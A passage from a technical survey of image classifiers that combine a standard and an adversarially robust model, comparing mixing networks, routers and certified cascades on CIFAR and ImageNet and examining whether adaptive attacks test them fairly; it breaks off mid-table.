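A mixture can improve on h with a much weaker detector, because many detection errors don't lower its accuracy. The mixing network can miss an attack without doing harm if h would also have misclassified the image. On CIFAR-100, even the strongest h in these experiments has a robust accuracy of only 42.67%, so it misclassifies more than half of attacked images. If the network mistakes a clean image for an attack, the mixture uses h's answer, which is usually right.

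Suppose a network gives all the weight to one model or the other, with the 81% detection rate and 28% false-alarm rate that Carlini and Wagner measured. Suppose also that its errors fall evenly across the images of CIFAR-100, where g is 16.16 points more accurate than h on clean images. False alarms would remove 28% of that difference, or about 4.5 points, leaving a gain of nearly 12 points over h. Missed attacks would remove 19% of h's robust accuracy, or about 8 points. A detector that rejected 28% of clean images outright would be almost useless by itself, but here it would allow a substantial gain in clean accuracy, though with a substantial loss of robustness. The detection rate assumes an attacker who ignores the detector, and one who targeted it could do much more damage.

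### What the mixing network reads

Bai and colleagues made two main changes to the detector. They gave it features from both g and h instead of from a single classifier, and they trained it on attacks designed to mislead it.

The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18. It receives the joined outputs of the first convolutional layers of g and h. At a later layer, it also receives the joined outputs of the two models' second blocks, after a small linear layer has reduced the number of outputs. Using features from two depths is a precaution against attacks that imitate a different image's features at one particular layer. The network then averages its features over the image and reduces them to a single number, which a sigmoid converts to a weight between 0 and 1.

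Freezing both base models during training avoids distorting their features in ways an attacker might exploit. But the mixing network depends on the pair it was trained with, because a new g would give it unfamiliar features.

### The training loss

One way to train the network is to minimise the cross-entropy of the mixture's final prediction (CE below), since the goal is a correct prediction. But h has already been trained on the training images. For the robust ResNet-18, accuracy under 10-step PGD is 93.01% on the training images but only 45.55% on the test images. When an attack targets h, g is usually the better choice on a test image, but the two models do about equally well on a training image, so moving weight to g during training does little to reduce the loss.

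The alternative is to treat the task as detection. Each training image has a target of 0 if g should be trusted and 1 if h should, depending on whether and how the image has been attacked. A *binary cross-entropy* (BCE) loss then penalises the distance between α(x) and the target. This avoids the problem with h's training accuracy but treats every image as equally important, even though α(x) matters a great deal when only one model is right and hardly at all when both are.

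Bai and colleagues combined the two losses and added their product:

loss = a · CE + b · BCE + c · CE · BCE

The product is small when the mixture already classifies the image correctly, so the detection penalty applies mainly to images where the weight affects the answer.

To compare versions of the loss on CIFAR-10, they shifted each trained network's output until the mixture had 90% clean accuracy, then measured accuracy under 20-step PGD.

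| Choice of weight | a | b | c | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α | – | – | – | 52.6% |
| CE only | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |
| BCE only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 54.5% |
| CE and BCE | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 52.8% |
| BCE and product | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 55.1% |

The best version uses the detection loss and the product, with no separate cross-entropy term. Adding the product improved on the detection loss alone by only 0.6 points, and each loss worked reasonably well by itself. The argument that neither loss is sufficient is therefore stronger in theory than in these results. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since adding the two losses without the product did worse than using either one. Doubling the sigmoid's input, which pushes the network's output closer to 0 or 1, raised the best result slightly, to 55.7%.

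The comparison with the fixed weight is more informative. At the same clean accuracy, letting α vary added a modest 2.5 to 3.1 points under PGD for the best loss. Bai and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with AutoAttack.

### Training on stronger attacks

An attacker with full knowledge of the system can follow the gradient through the mixing network as well as through g and h. This opens a new line of attack: push α(x) down, so that the mixture relies on g, and fool g at the same time. Bai and colleagues trained three mixing networks, each on clean images and one kind of attack:

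- *Gray-box PGD* takes 20 steps using the gradients of g and h, but not that of the mixing network.
- *White-box PGD* takes 20 steps using the gradient of the whole system.
- *AutoAttack* also uses the gradient of the whole system. To save time, the training images came only from its two AutoPGD attacks, while the tests used all four parts.

They varied the attack radius and the number of steps during training to keep the network from becoming tuned to one setting. They also added a randomly weighted term that pushed α(x) down. They tested the network against all three attacks and a fourth, *adaptive AutoAttack*, which includes a term for lowering α(x).

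The CIFAR-100 mixtures combine the standard ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, which is weaker than the 2023 network used in the earlier comparisons. For h alone, there is no mixing network to attack, so the two forms of PGD are the same, as are the two forms of AutoAttack.

| Mixing network trained on | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
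| h alone | 69.17% | 40.86% | 40.86% | 36.98% | 36.98% |
| Gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

With the gray-box network, the mixture gains nearly 15 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point under the attack the network trained on. But when the attacker can also use the mixing network's gradient, accuracy falls by more than 9 points, and under AutoAttack it falls to 23.54%, compared with 36.98% for h alone. The network recognises familiar attacks but misses stronger ones, the same failure that Carlini and Wagner found in detectors.

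Training on AutoAttack recovers most of the lost robustness. The mixture then correctly classifies 1,173 more of the 10,000 clean images than h does, and 404 fewer of the attacked ones. The extra robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points compared with the other two networks, presumably because training on harder attacks makes the network rely less on g.

On CIFAR-10, the same experiment used the standard ResNet-18 and the TRADES network with β = 6.

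| Mixing network trained on | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h alone | 84.92% | 57.16% | 57.16% | 53.09% | 53.09% |
| Gray-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| White-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| AutoAttack | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |

The mixtures gain about 7 points of clean accuracy and are as robust as h against PGD, but not against AutoAttack. Even the best version gains 6.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 10.3 points of robust accuracy against AutoAttack, so it would make more mistakes than h alone on a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

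The white-box mixture in this table also has higher clean and PGD accuracy than the best mixture in the comparison of losses, which had 90% and 55.1%. Bai and colleagues describe the two settings as the same, but some detail of the training must have differed, so the 2.5-point advantage over a fixed weight is best taken as a rough estimate.

Bai and colleagues say it is unclear how varied the training attacks have to be, and that nobody can cover every possible attack. However, they cite one encouraging test by other researchers, *OODRobustBench* (2023), which evaluates models on kinds of attack not used in training. By their account, the mixture was more robust to these attacks than the robust model it contains, and also more accurate on clean images.

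### The strongest mixtures

For their main results, Bai and colleagues trained mixing networks on AutoAttack for more accurate pairs of models, using the fine-tuned ResNet-152 networks as g. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | h alone, clean | h alone, robust | Mixture, clean | Mixture, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.23% | 68.06% |
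| CIFAR-100, 2023 robust model | 75.22% | 42.67% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 2020 robust model | 69.17% | 36.98% | 80.18% | 35.15% |

With the 2023 robust model, the CIFAR-100 mixture gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, only h had a higher robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, and no listed model came within about ten points of the mixture's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the mixture gained 2.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy, which cut clean errors by 29.3% and kept 96.3% of h's robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues attribute the small clean gain to the dataset, since h's clean accuracy was already within about five points of g's.

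At test time, the mixing network in these models can vary its output only within a narrow range, so the models are much less adaptive than their name suggests. Bai and colleagues let the output take any value between 0 and 1 during training, so that the attacks could exploit it fully, then compressed it for testing. By the margin lemma, each end of the compressed range corresponds to a margin that h must exceed to guarantee that it determines the answer.

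| Mixture | Range of α(x) | Margin h needs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 to 1 | 0 to 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 robust model | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 2020 robust model | 0.815 to 0.915 | 0.09 to 0.23 |

The narrow range limits the harm an attacker can do through the mixing network. On CIFAR-10, even an attacker with complete control of α(x) could only lower it to 0.96, and h would still determine the answer wherever its margin stayed above 0.04. For an h with proven margins, the same limit would allow a certificate that uses the lowest permitted α in place of the fixed one. But the narrow range also means that the network only adjusts how confident h has to be to determine the answer, and the choice between the models then depends on h's confidence.

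The two CIFAR-100 mixtures built on the 2020 robust model give a rough idea of this restriction's effect. In the experiment on training attacks, the AutoAttack-trained version had 80.90% clean and 32.94% robust accuracy. The restricted version has 80.18% and 35.15%, a gain of 2.2 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 0.7 points in clean accuracy. The restriction may not explain the whole difference, because Bai and colleagues also tripled the scale of g's logits and averaged the mixing network's weights during training.

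For the 2023 robust model, a fixed-weight mixture of the same pair, without reshaped logits, had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 images. The mixing network had 85.21% and 38.72%, clearly a better trade-off, so it helps much more on CIFAR-100 than its small gain under PGD on CIFAR-10 would suggest. A similar improvement is possible without a learned weight. The MixedNUTS mixture that Bai and colleagues later built from the same two models has 2.1 points less clean accuracy than adaptive smoothing but 3.1 points more robust accuracy.

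## Can each input be sent to just one of the two models?

If α(x) can only be 0 or 1, one model supplies the whole answer for each image. Write s(x) = 1 when the router sends image x to the robust model h, and s(x) = 0 when it sends x to the standard model g. The combined classifier is then

F(x) = s(x) · h(x) + (1 − s(x)) · g(x)

### When a router is robust

For an image of class y, F withstands every attack within the radius ε only if each permitted alteration x′ meets one of these conditions:

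- s(x′) = 1 and h(x′) = y
- s(x′) = 0 and g(x′) = y

So even if h is right throughout the neighbourhood, the router must still send h every alteration that fools g. For a standard model, nearly every image has such alterations close by.

Suppose an attacker can shift a picture of a cat in one direction by an amount t, where t = 1 is the full attack radius. The robust model predicts "cat" throughout, but its margin falls steadily from 0.50 at t = 0 to 0.20 at t = 1. The standard model predicts "cat" up to t = 0.1 and "dog" beyond that. The router uses the robust model when that model's margin is at least 0.30, and the standard model otherwise.

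| Shift t | Margin of h | Model used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | h | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | h | cat |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | g | dog |
| 1 | 0.20 | g | dog |

The attack succeeds once t passes 0.67, although h never misclassifies the attacked image. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would stop this attack, but g would then correct fewer of h's errors on clean images.

An attacker can also get an image sent to h. If h misclassifies a clean image with low confidence and g classifies it correctly, the attacker can change the result just by raising h's confidence in its wrong answer. This would work even if g were robust.

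### Two robust models can make a fragile router

Routing can fail even when every model has a proven guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies *cascades*, which try several certified models in a fixed order. A cascade returns the first certified prediction, along with its certificate. If no model can certify its prediction, the cascade returns the last model's prediction.

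The flaw appears in an example on a number line, where the attack radius is 1 and a picture of a cat is at position 0. Both models predict "cat" below a boundary and "dog" above it. The boundary is at −0.5 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. Each model can certify its answer for any input at least 1 away from its own boundary.

At position 0, the first model's boundary is only 0.5 away, so it has no certificate. The second model's boundary is 1.2 away, so the cascade outputs "cat" and reports it as certified. The attacker moves the picture to 0.8. The first model's boundary is now 1.3 away, so its answer, "dog", is certified and the cascade returns it. The second model outputs "cat" everywhere within the attack radius, but the cascade no longer uses it.

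Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this principle and ran it on cascades that other researchers had trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under the attack was 11%. In almost every experiment, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model. The certificates were valid for the individual models but didn't cover the choice between them.

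### Certifying the router as well

*Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a large, accurate *core network*, which corresponds to g, with a smaller certified network, h. The method, ACE, works with any such pair and doesn't retrain the core network. It can use either of two kinds of router.

One router uses the *entropy* of h's probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is low when h is confident. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08. With a threshold of 0.4, the router would send the first image to h and the second to g. The alternative is to train a separate *selection network*, a two-class classifier, to predict which images h can certify. In *ACE*, the code published by eth-sri, the recommended starting point for this network is the weights of the certified network.

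A proof for the whole system has to cover the router and the model it selects:

1. Calculate bounds on the router's output over every permitted alteration. One method in the code, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network, layer by layer.
2. If the bounds show that the router always selects h, calculate bounds on h's logits over the same alterations.
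3. If the lowest possible logit for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible logit for every other class, the answer cannot change.

If step 1 does not establish which model the router will choose, the proof would also have to cover g. The code can attempt this, but eth-sri advises users to turn it off because the core networks are usually too large and were not trained in a way that makes a proof feasible.

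On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. They say no earlier method had combined such high clean accuracy with a non-trivial guarantee at that radius.

### How accuracy changes with the share sent to each model

Layer-by-layer bounds become too loose or too expensive for large networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, therefore rebuilt the method with randomized smoothing and called it ACES. It smooths both the router and h by averaging over noisy copies of the image, while g processes the original image once. There are three possible outcomes:

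- If the smoothed router selects h with enough statistical confidence, ACES returns h's class. The certified radius is the smaller of the router's radius and h's.
- If the router selects g with enough confidence, ACES returns g's class without a guarantee.
- If the test is inconclusive, ACES returns the class that g and h agree on. If they disagree, it gives no answer.

On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues used a smoothed ResNet-50 as h and an EfficientNet-B7 as g, with an entropy router. Raising the entropy threshold sends more images to h. The certified accuracies below are for ℓ₂ radii of 0.5 and 1.0.

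| Entropy threshold | Images sent to h | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 0.6 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Moving the first images from h to g reduces robustness only slightly. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 sends 22% of images to g, which adds 11.6 points of clean accuracy and removes only 3.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. h has low confidence on these images, so it could rarely certify them. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 adds another 11.2 points of clean accuracy but removes 11.0 points of certified accuracy. Lowering it to 0.0 adds a further 3.4 points of clean accuracy and removes every guarantee.

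Certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of images sent to h. At a threshold of 0.1, the router sends 45.0% of images to h, but its choice is certified at radius 1.0 for only 31.8% of all images. The other 13.2% go to h when clean, but the proof doesn't rule out an attack that diverts them to g. Among the 31.8%, h's answer is correct and certified for nearly nine in ten. So at this setting, the router accounts for most of the gap between the share of images sent to h and the share with a full guarantee.

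Which type of router works better depends on the method of proof. Horváth and colleagues report that a separate selection network worked much better with layer-by-layer bounds, but entropy worked better with smoothing. Entropy is also convenient because it comes from h's own outputs, so they could evaluate the whole range of thresholds without running either model again.

ACES does better against single smoothed models than fixed-weight averaging did. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 15.8 points higher than that of a single ResNet-50 with the same average certified radius. Part of that gain comes from the stronger EfficientNet, but ACES also did better with a second ResNet-50 as g. On CIFAR-10, it beat single networks across a range of noise levels, although the single networks came close when tested at the noise level they were trained on.

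The form of ACES's guarantee helps explain its advantage over averaging. Averaging shortens h's certified radius on every image, whereas ACES keeps h's full radius for an image unless the router's radius is shorter. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Horváth and colleagues averaged the radius over all images, and Bai and colleagues used a looser bound than necessary for their mixtures.

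### Routing inside a single network

Before ACE, *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used entropy to route images within one network. It added output layers, or *early exits*, at several depths. An image leaves at the first exit whose entropy falls below a threshold, so easy images need less computation.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments show that an attacker can exploit an exit left out of adversarial training. When they trained a ResNet-38 with six early exits on attacks against its final output only, it kept 42.74% accuracy under 20-step PGD aimed at that output, but only 5.58% under an attack on the second early exit. They then trained the network on attacks chosen for their effect across all the exits. This version had 83.79% clean accuracy and at least 43.32% under each attack tested. It used 27% less computation than an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-38, which reached 83.62%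 clean accuracy and 42.29% under attack.

The attacker had full access to the network, but the attacks raised the exits' classification losses and didn't directly target the entropy thresholds. Hu and colleagues also measured robustness as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, which could give a lower figure. All their exits were adversarially trained, so the method saves computation by choosing among robust outputs but doesn't recover accuracy from a standard model.

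Li and Xu (2023), in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*, used a soft gate instead. They froze a standard vision transformer and added two small modules to each block, one trained for accuracy and the other for robustness. A gate weights the two modules' features separately for different parts of the image. When training weighted accuracy and robustness equally, the network reached 83.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 38.0% under PGD. The attacker had full access to the network, but the attack was a weak test because it used five PGD steps at ε = 1/255.

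### The dual-model mixture of experts

The 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues averages the standard and robust models with a fixed α. Its routers choose only within each model, which is a separate mixture of four experts. Each model's router is a single fully connected layer that picks one expert per image.

Ordinary adversarial training worked poorly with this design. Between epochs 80 and 90, clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10, because the router began sending attacked images to an expert that had not become robust. Zhang and colleagues added a loss term that trains the router's second-choice expert to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 53.74% to 69.09%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.08% to 77.81%.

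They then averaged this robust mixture with a standard one at α = 0.7, after training the two either separately or jointly. They attacked the whole system and also tested it on images altered to fool only the standard mixture.

| CIFAR-10 | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.81% | 92.29% |
| PGD on the whole system | 67.81% | 74.62% |
| PGD on the standard half | 52.93% | 68.73% |
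| AutoAttack on the whole system | 33.64% | 54.55% |
| AutoAttack on the standard half | 14.34% | 45.55% |

In every column, attacking only the standard half lowered accuracy more than attacking the whole system. Someone attacking the whole system could reuse the alterations made for the standard half, so the attacks on the whole system were too weak. The jointly trained pair's robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.55%, and the separately trained pair's at most 14.34%. The same problem appears on TinyImageNet at ε = 2/255, where AutoAttack left the jointly trained pair with 52.91% accuracy when aimed at the whole system and 28.82% when aimed at the standard half.

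The routers may be part of the cause. Picking a single expert is an abrupt choice that gives an attack no useful gradient. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues built an attack that replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the experts. It lowered the standard mixture's accuracy from 52.54% to 46.02%, but PGD aimed at the experts alone lowered it to 3.11%. They report results for the weighted-average attack only on single mixtures, not on the dual model.

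The experts were also much easier to attack than the router. PGD aimed at the standard mixture's router left 54.67% accuracy. This offers little reassurance about routing between g and h, because an image sent to the wrong expert in a mixture of experts may still be classified correctly, while an attacked image sent to g almost certainly won't be.

### Gates that switch on a correction for CLIP

Two recent defences for CLIP also try to treat clean and attacked images differently, but they use a single copy of CLIP instead of combining two classifiers. A gate controls how strongly the defence alters the image before CLIP classifies it.

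*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) introduced the *test-time counterattack* (TTC), which searches for a small change to the image that moves its vector as far as possible from where it started. If an attack has pushed the vector towards the wrong description, moving it away may restore the correct answer. The method needs neither the correct class nor any fine-tuning.

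On a clean image, the same change can do harm. TTC therefore adds random noise to the image and measures how far the vector moves, as a sign of whether someone has attacked it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, replaced this distance with a score based on the angle between vectors, averaged over several noisy copies:

d(x) = 1 − average cosine similarity between the vectors of x and its noisy copies

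The gate turns this score into a weight, w = σ(γ · (τ − d(x))), where σ is the sigmoid, τ the threshold and γ the steepness. The image then receives w times the counterattack plus (1 − w) times random noise. They describe a high d(x) as a sign of an attack, but the formula contradicts this explanation by giving such an image a smaller share of the counterattack.

The DOC method also adds random directions and momentum to the search for the counterattack. The accuracies are averages over 16 datasets, with attacks at ε = 4/255.

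| Method | Clean | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51% | 0.06% |
| TTC | 55.63% | 21.22% |
| DOC | 58.26% | 31.02% |

The gate mainly protects clean accuracy. Adding only the new gate to TTC raised clean accuracy from 55.66% to 58.23% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.97% to 22.66%. The new search without the gate raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 26.07%. Averages also obscure large drops in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, DOC lowered it from 59.72% to 41.91%.

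Jiang and colleagues define an attack that maximises CLIP's classification loss, with no term for the gate or the counterattack. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for an image that still fools CLIP after the correction. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

### Routing compared with averaging

Routing can take less computation than averaging, but the saving depends on the router's input. Averaging the CIFAR-100 pair in *MixedNUTS* takes about 108 billion operations per image, 78 billion of them for h. A router based on h's confidence must always run h, so if it sends 30% of images to g, the average is 87 billion operations. With the same split, a small separate router that chose before either model ran would need about 64 billion operations plus its own, but an attacker could then target that extra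 network.

Routing and averaging have similar guarantees despite their different designs. A separate router needs its own proof, as in ACE. If the router instead uses h's margin, it is enough for that margin to stay above the threshold throughout the attack radius. The margin lemma for averaging has the same condition, with the threshold set to (1 − α)/α.

The two methods differ below that threshold. Suppose α = 0.8, which gives a threshold of 0.25, and h assigns 0.60 to "cat" and 0.36 to "dog". Because h's margin is 0.24, a router with the same threshold uses g's answer, however unsure g is. If g assigns 0.55 to "dog" and 0.45 to "cat", the router outputs "dog". The average gives "cat" 0.57 and "dog" 0.40, so it keeps h's answer and would switch to "dog" only if g were much more confident.

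Averaging never does worse than this router on an image that h classifies correctly. Above the threshold, both methods follow h. Below it, the router is right only if g is right, and then the average is right too because both models favour the correct class. When h is wrong, the router may do better, because it uses every correction from g below the threshold, while the average uses one only if g is also confident enough.

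Standard models are rarely unsure, even when an attack has fooled them, so averaging the two models' outputs would usually give the same answer as routing on h's margin. MixedNUTS removes most of the remaining difference by making g's output one-hot.

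## Do the reported gains survive attacks designed for the mixture?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier. This possible error matters a great deal for mixtures, because their measured loss of robustness is so small. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy and gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy. An attack that fooled it on another 5% of images would make that tradeoff much worse.

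### What a fair test requires

The attacker should know both models, the mixing rule and any mixing network or router, and should be able to compute gradients through all of them. Even then, the gradient can be a poor guide for the attack, because one model can dominate it. Suppose h has weight α = 0.8 and, for a clean picture of a cat, g gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999 and h gives it 0.9. A small change in a model's logit for "cat" changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). The mixture's sensitivity to g's logit is therefore about 0.2 × 0.000001, while its sensitivity to h's logit is 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, which is 360,000 times larger. Unless g's logits are far more sensitive to the pixels than h's, PGD's first steps target h, the harder model to fool.

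A tester can get around this by attacking g and h separately and trying the altered images on the mixture. Bai and colleagues did this for their fixed-weight mixtures and relate the idea to MORA, an attack by Gao and colleagues (2022) that reweighs the members of an ensemble. For the jointly trained mixtures of experts from 2025, this check lowered measured accuracy by 9 points.

Reusing AutoAttack's images to test a second model can overstate that model's robustness, because AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the first model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found this problem in tests of SODEF, a defence that passes a robust network's features through a layer that solves a differential equation, and reported it in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had prepared against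 the TRADES network inside it. Croce and colleagues then used AutoPGD and passed on every altered image, including those that had not fooled the TRADES network. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the TRADES network alone.

A fair test also needs an attack that doesn't use gradients. If such an attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients were misleading. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, still relies on the model's scores and works poorly if they hardly change. *Decision-based* attacks such as RayS use only the predicted class, so a defence can't stop them by flattening its scores. Croce and colleagues recommend trying both kinds.

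### How a mixture can hide its gradients

The simplest mistake is to give an attack program probabilities instead of logits, so that it applies softmax a second time. With ten classes, the second softmax can't produce a probability above 0.23, even if the model gives one class a probability of 1, and the loss can vary by at most 1.

AutoAttack's other loss, which divides one difference of logits by another, also loses information when it is given probabilities instead. Suppose an attack step changes a model's logits for cat, dog and horse from 30, 5 and 0 to 28, 6 and 0. With logits, the loss rises from −0.83 to −0.79, so the attack can measure its progress. With probabilities, the loss stays at −1, because the probability of cat rounds to 1 in single-precision arithmetic both times and the other two are negligible. Taking the logarithm of the mixed probabilities, as Bai and colleagues do,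 restores the lost differences.

MixedNUTS has two further obstacles that the logarithm does not remove. The first is g's one-hot output, which gives the attacker no gradient because it stays constant until g's top two logits cross.

The second is the reshaping of h's logits. With the constants fitted for CIFAR-100, the transformation multiplies a small change in a normalised logit by about 11 if the logit is 4, but by only about 0.0007 if it is 2. An attacker trying to promote a wrong class with a normalised logit of 2 therefore gets almost no gradient, although the class could become dangerous once its logit had risen.

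### The attack on MixedNUTS

Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS through a smooth stand-in that omits the one-hot step and mostly goes around the reshaping:

stand-in = log[(1 − α_d) · softmax(g) + 0.9 · α_d · softmax(h) + 0.1 · α_d · softmax(M(h))]

M is the transformation of h's logits. The stand-in keeps a 10% share of it so that the attack still partly accounts for its effect. The weight α_d is fitted the same way as α, but without the clamp and the power, because a weight of 0.986 suits only the reshaped probabilities.

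The attacks use the stand-in in two ways. The *transfer* attack computes both the loss and the gradient on the stand-in, then tests the altered images on the real mixture. The *direct bypass* computes the loss from the real mixture's output and takes only the gradient from the stand-in. The target in the table is the robust accuracy that the parameter search was set to keep, which is 98.5% of h's on CIFAR and 99% on ImageNet.

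| Dataset | h alone | Target | Transfer version | Direct bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 70.00% | 69.71% | 70.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 42.03% | 41.80% | 41.91% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 58.96% | 58.50% | 58.62% |

The two versions agree to within 0.4 points, and the reported results use the lower figures. This is somewhat reassuring, but both versions follow the same stand-in and could share its weaknesses.

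The transfer attack's results are 0.2 to 0.5 points below the targets, which fits the earlier sign that the parameter search overestimates some of h's margins. A stronger attack could widen the gap.

Bai and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-100 attack without bypassing the reshaping, but still replaced the one-hot step. Measured robust accuracy rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, which is higher than that of h alone. This result is suspicious because any attack that makes h confidently wrong also fools the mixture, whatever g predicts. The mixture could therefore be more robust than h only if g still classified some attacked images correctly, which a standard model rarely does.

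In this weaker test, Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass in place it found none, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that the bypass solves the problem. But even with Square Attack, the weaker test missed at least 117 images that the bypass exposed, so Square Attack caught only about a tenth of the error. AutoAttack issues a warning that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 points, which is 20 images here. The 12 images would not have triggered the warning, although the measured accuracy was more than a point too high.

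Square Attack can therefore expose a weakness, but its failure is only weak evidence that the mixture is robust. A decision-based attack would be a better check on MixedNUTS, and Bai and colleagues don't report one. Another useful test would directly target the switch between the models, by shrinking the gap between the probabilities h assigns to its own predicted class and to g's until g determines the answer, while keeping g wrong. The stand-in attack does both only indirectly, through the loss of a smooth average.

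### The attack on the mixing network

Bai and colleagues tested the mixing networks trained on AutoAttack against both ordinary AutoAttack and an adaptive version that also pushes α(x) down. The adaptive version reduced robust accuracy only slightly further, from 32.94% to 32.80% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.78% to 42.66% on CIFAR-10, or by 14 and 12 images out of 10,000.

These drops are too small to show much. On CIFAR-100, the network trained only on gray-box PGD was more accurate against the adaptive attack (23.78%) than against ordinary AutoAttack (23.54%). An attack that keeps every part of AutoAttack and adds another can't succeed on fewer images, except by chance. Either the random starting points shift the results by about a quarter of a point, or the new part replaced something useful. In both cases, a drop of 0.14 points could mean that the network resists manipulation or that the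 attack is too weak to manipulate it.

Croce and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack is no stronger than an ordinary one. One of their cases, AID-purifier, resembles a mixing network. It trains a small network on a robust classifier's intermediate signals to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, then adjusts each image until this network classifies it as clean. The AID-purifier paper reported 52.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that an attack combining the classification loss with the small network's output was no more effective than an ordinary attack. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole system with AutoPGD and measured 43.8%, compared with 49.3% for the robust classifier alone.

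There is better evidence that the attacks on adaptive smoothing reach the mixing network. Ordinary AutoAttack, which follows the gradient through the mixing network, severely damaged the CIFAR-100 mixture that used the gray-box network. An attack that exposes such a large weakness in one network would probably expose a similar one in another.

Bai and colleagues don't report the α-lowering attack on their strongest mixtures, but the narrow range of α(x) limits the effect it could have. For the CIFAR-100 mixture with the 2023 robust model, the range is 0.84 to 0.99. The gap between the mixture's probabilities for the correct class and any other class changes linearly with α, so if the correct class leads at both 0.84 and 0.99, it also leads at every weight in between.

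This suggests a test that avoids the mixing network. A tester could attack with α fixed at 0.84, then at 0.99, and count an image as robust only if it survives both attacks. An image that withstands every possible attack at both weights is safe whatever the mixing network does. The test might overcount vulnerable images, but the mixing network couldn't cause it to miss a weakness.

### Randomized mixtures and their re-evaluation

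A test that looks reasonable can fail badly, as happened with an earlier method that also used two classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), by Pinot and colleagues, proposed choosing between two models at random for each image. The first is an ordinary adversarially trained network, and the second is trained on images altered to fool the first. The attacker knows both models and the probability of choosing each, but not which one will be used.

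Pinot and colleagues tested the pair with PGD and found it about 15 points more robust than the first model alone. Because the defence chooses between the two networks at random, they followed the usual advice for testing random defences and had PGD maximise the networks' *average* loss, weighted by how often each is chosen.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that an attack on the average loss can move the input in the wrong direction. For linear classifiers, the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' gradient directions, so PGD behaves as if it were attacking a single classifier that may be neither of the two.

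In a small example of the effect, an image has two features, both equal to 0.9. The first model is correct when the first feature is positive, and the second model is correct when the second feature is positive. The system picks each model half the time, and the attacker can move the image by a total distance of up to 1.

| Change to the two features | New values | Average cross-entropy | Accuracy |
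|---|---|---|---|
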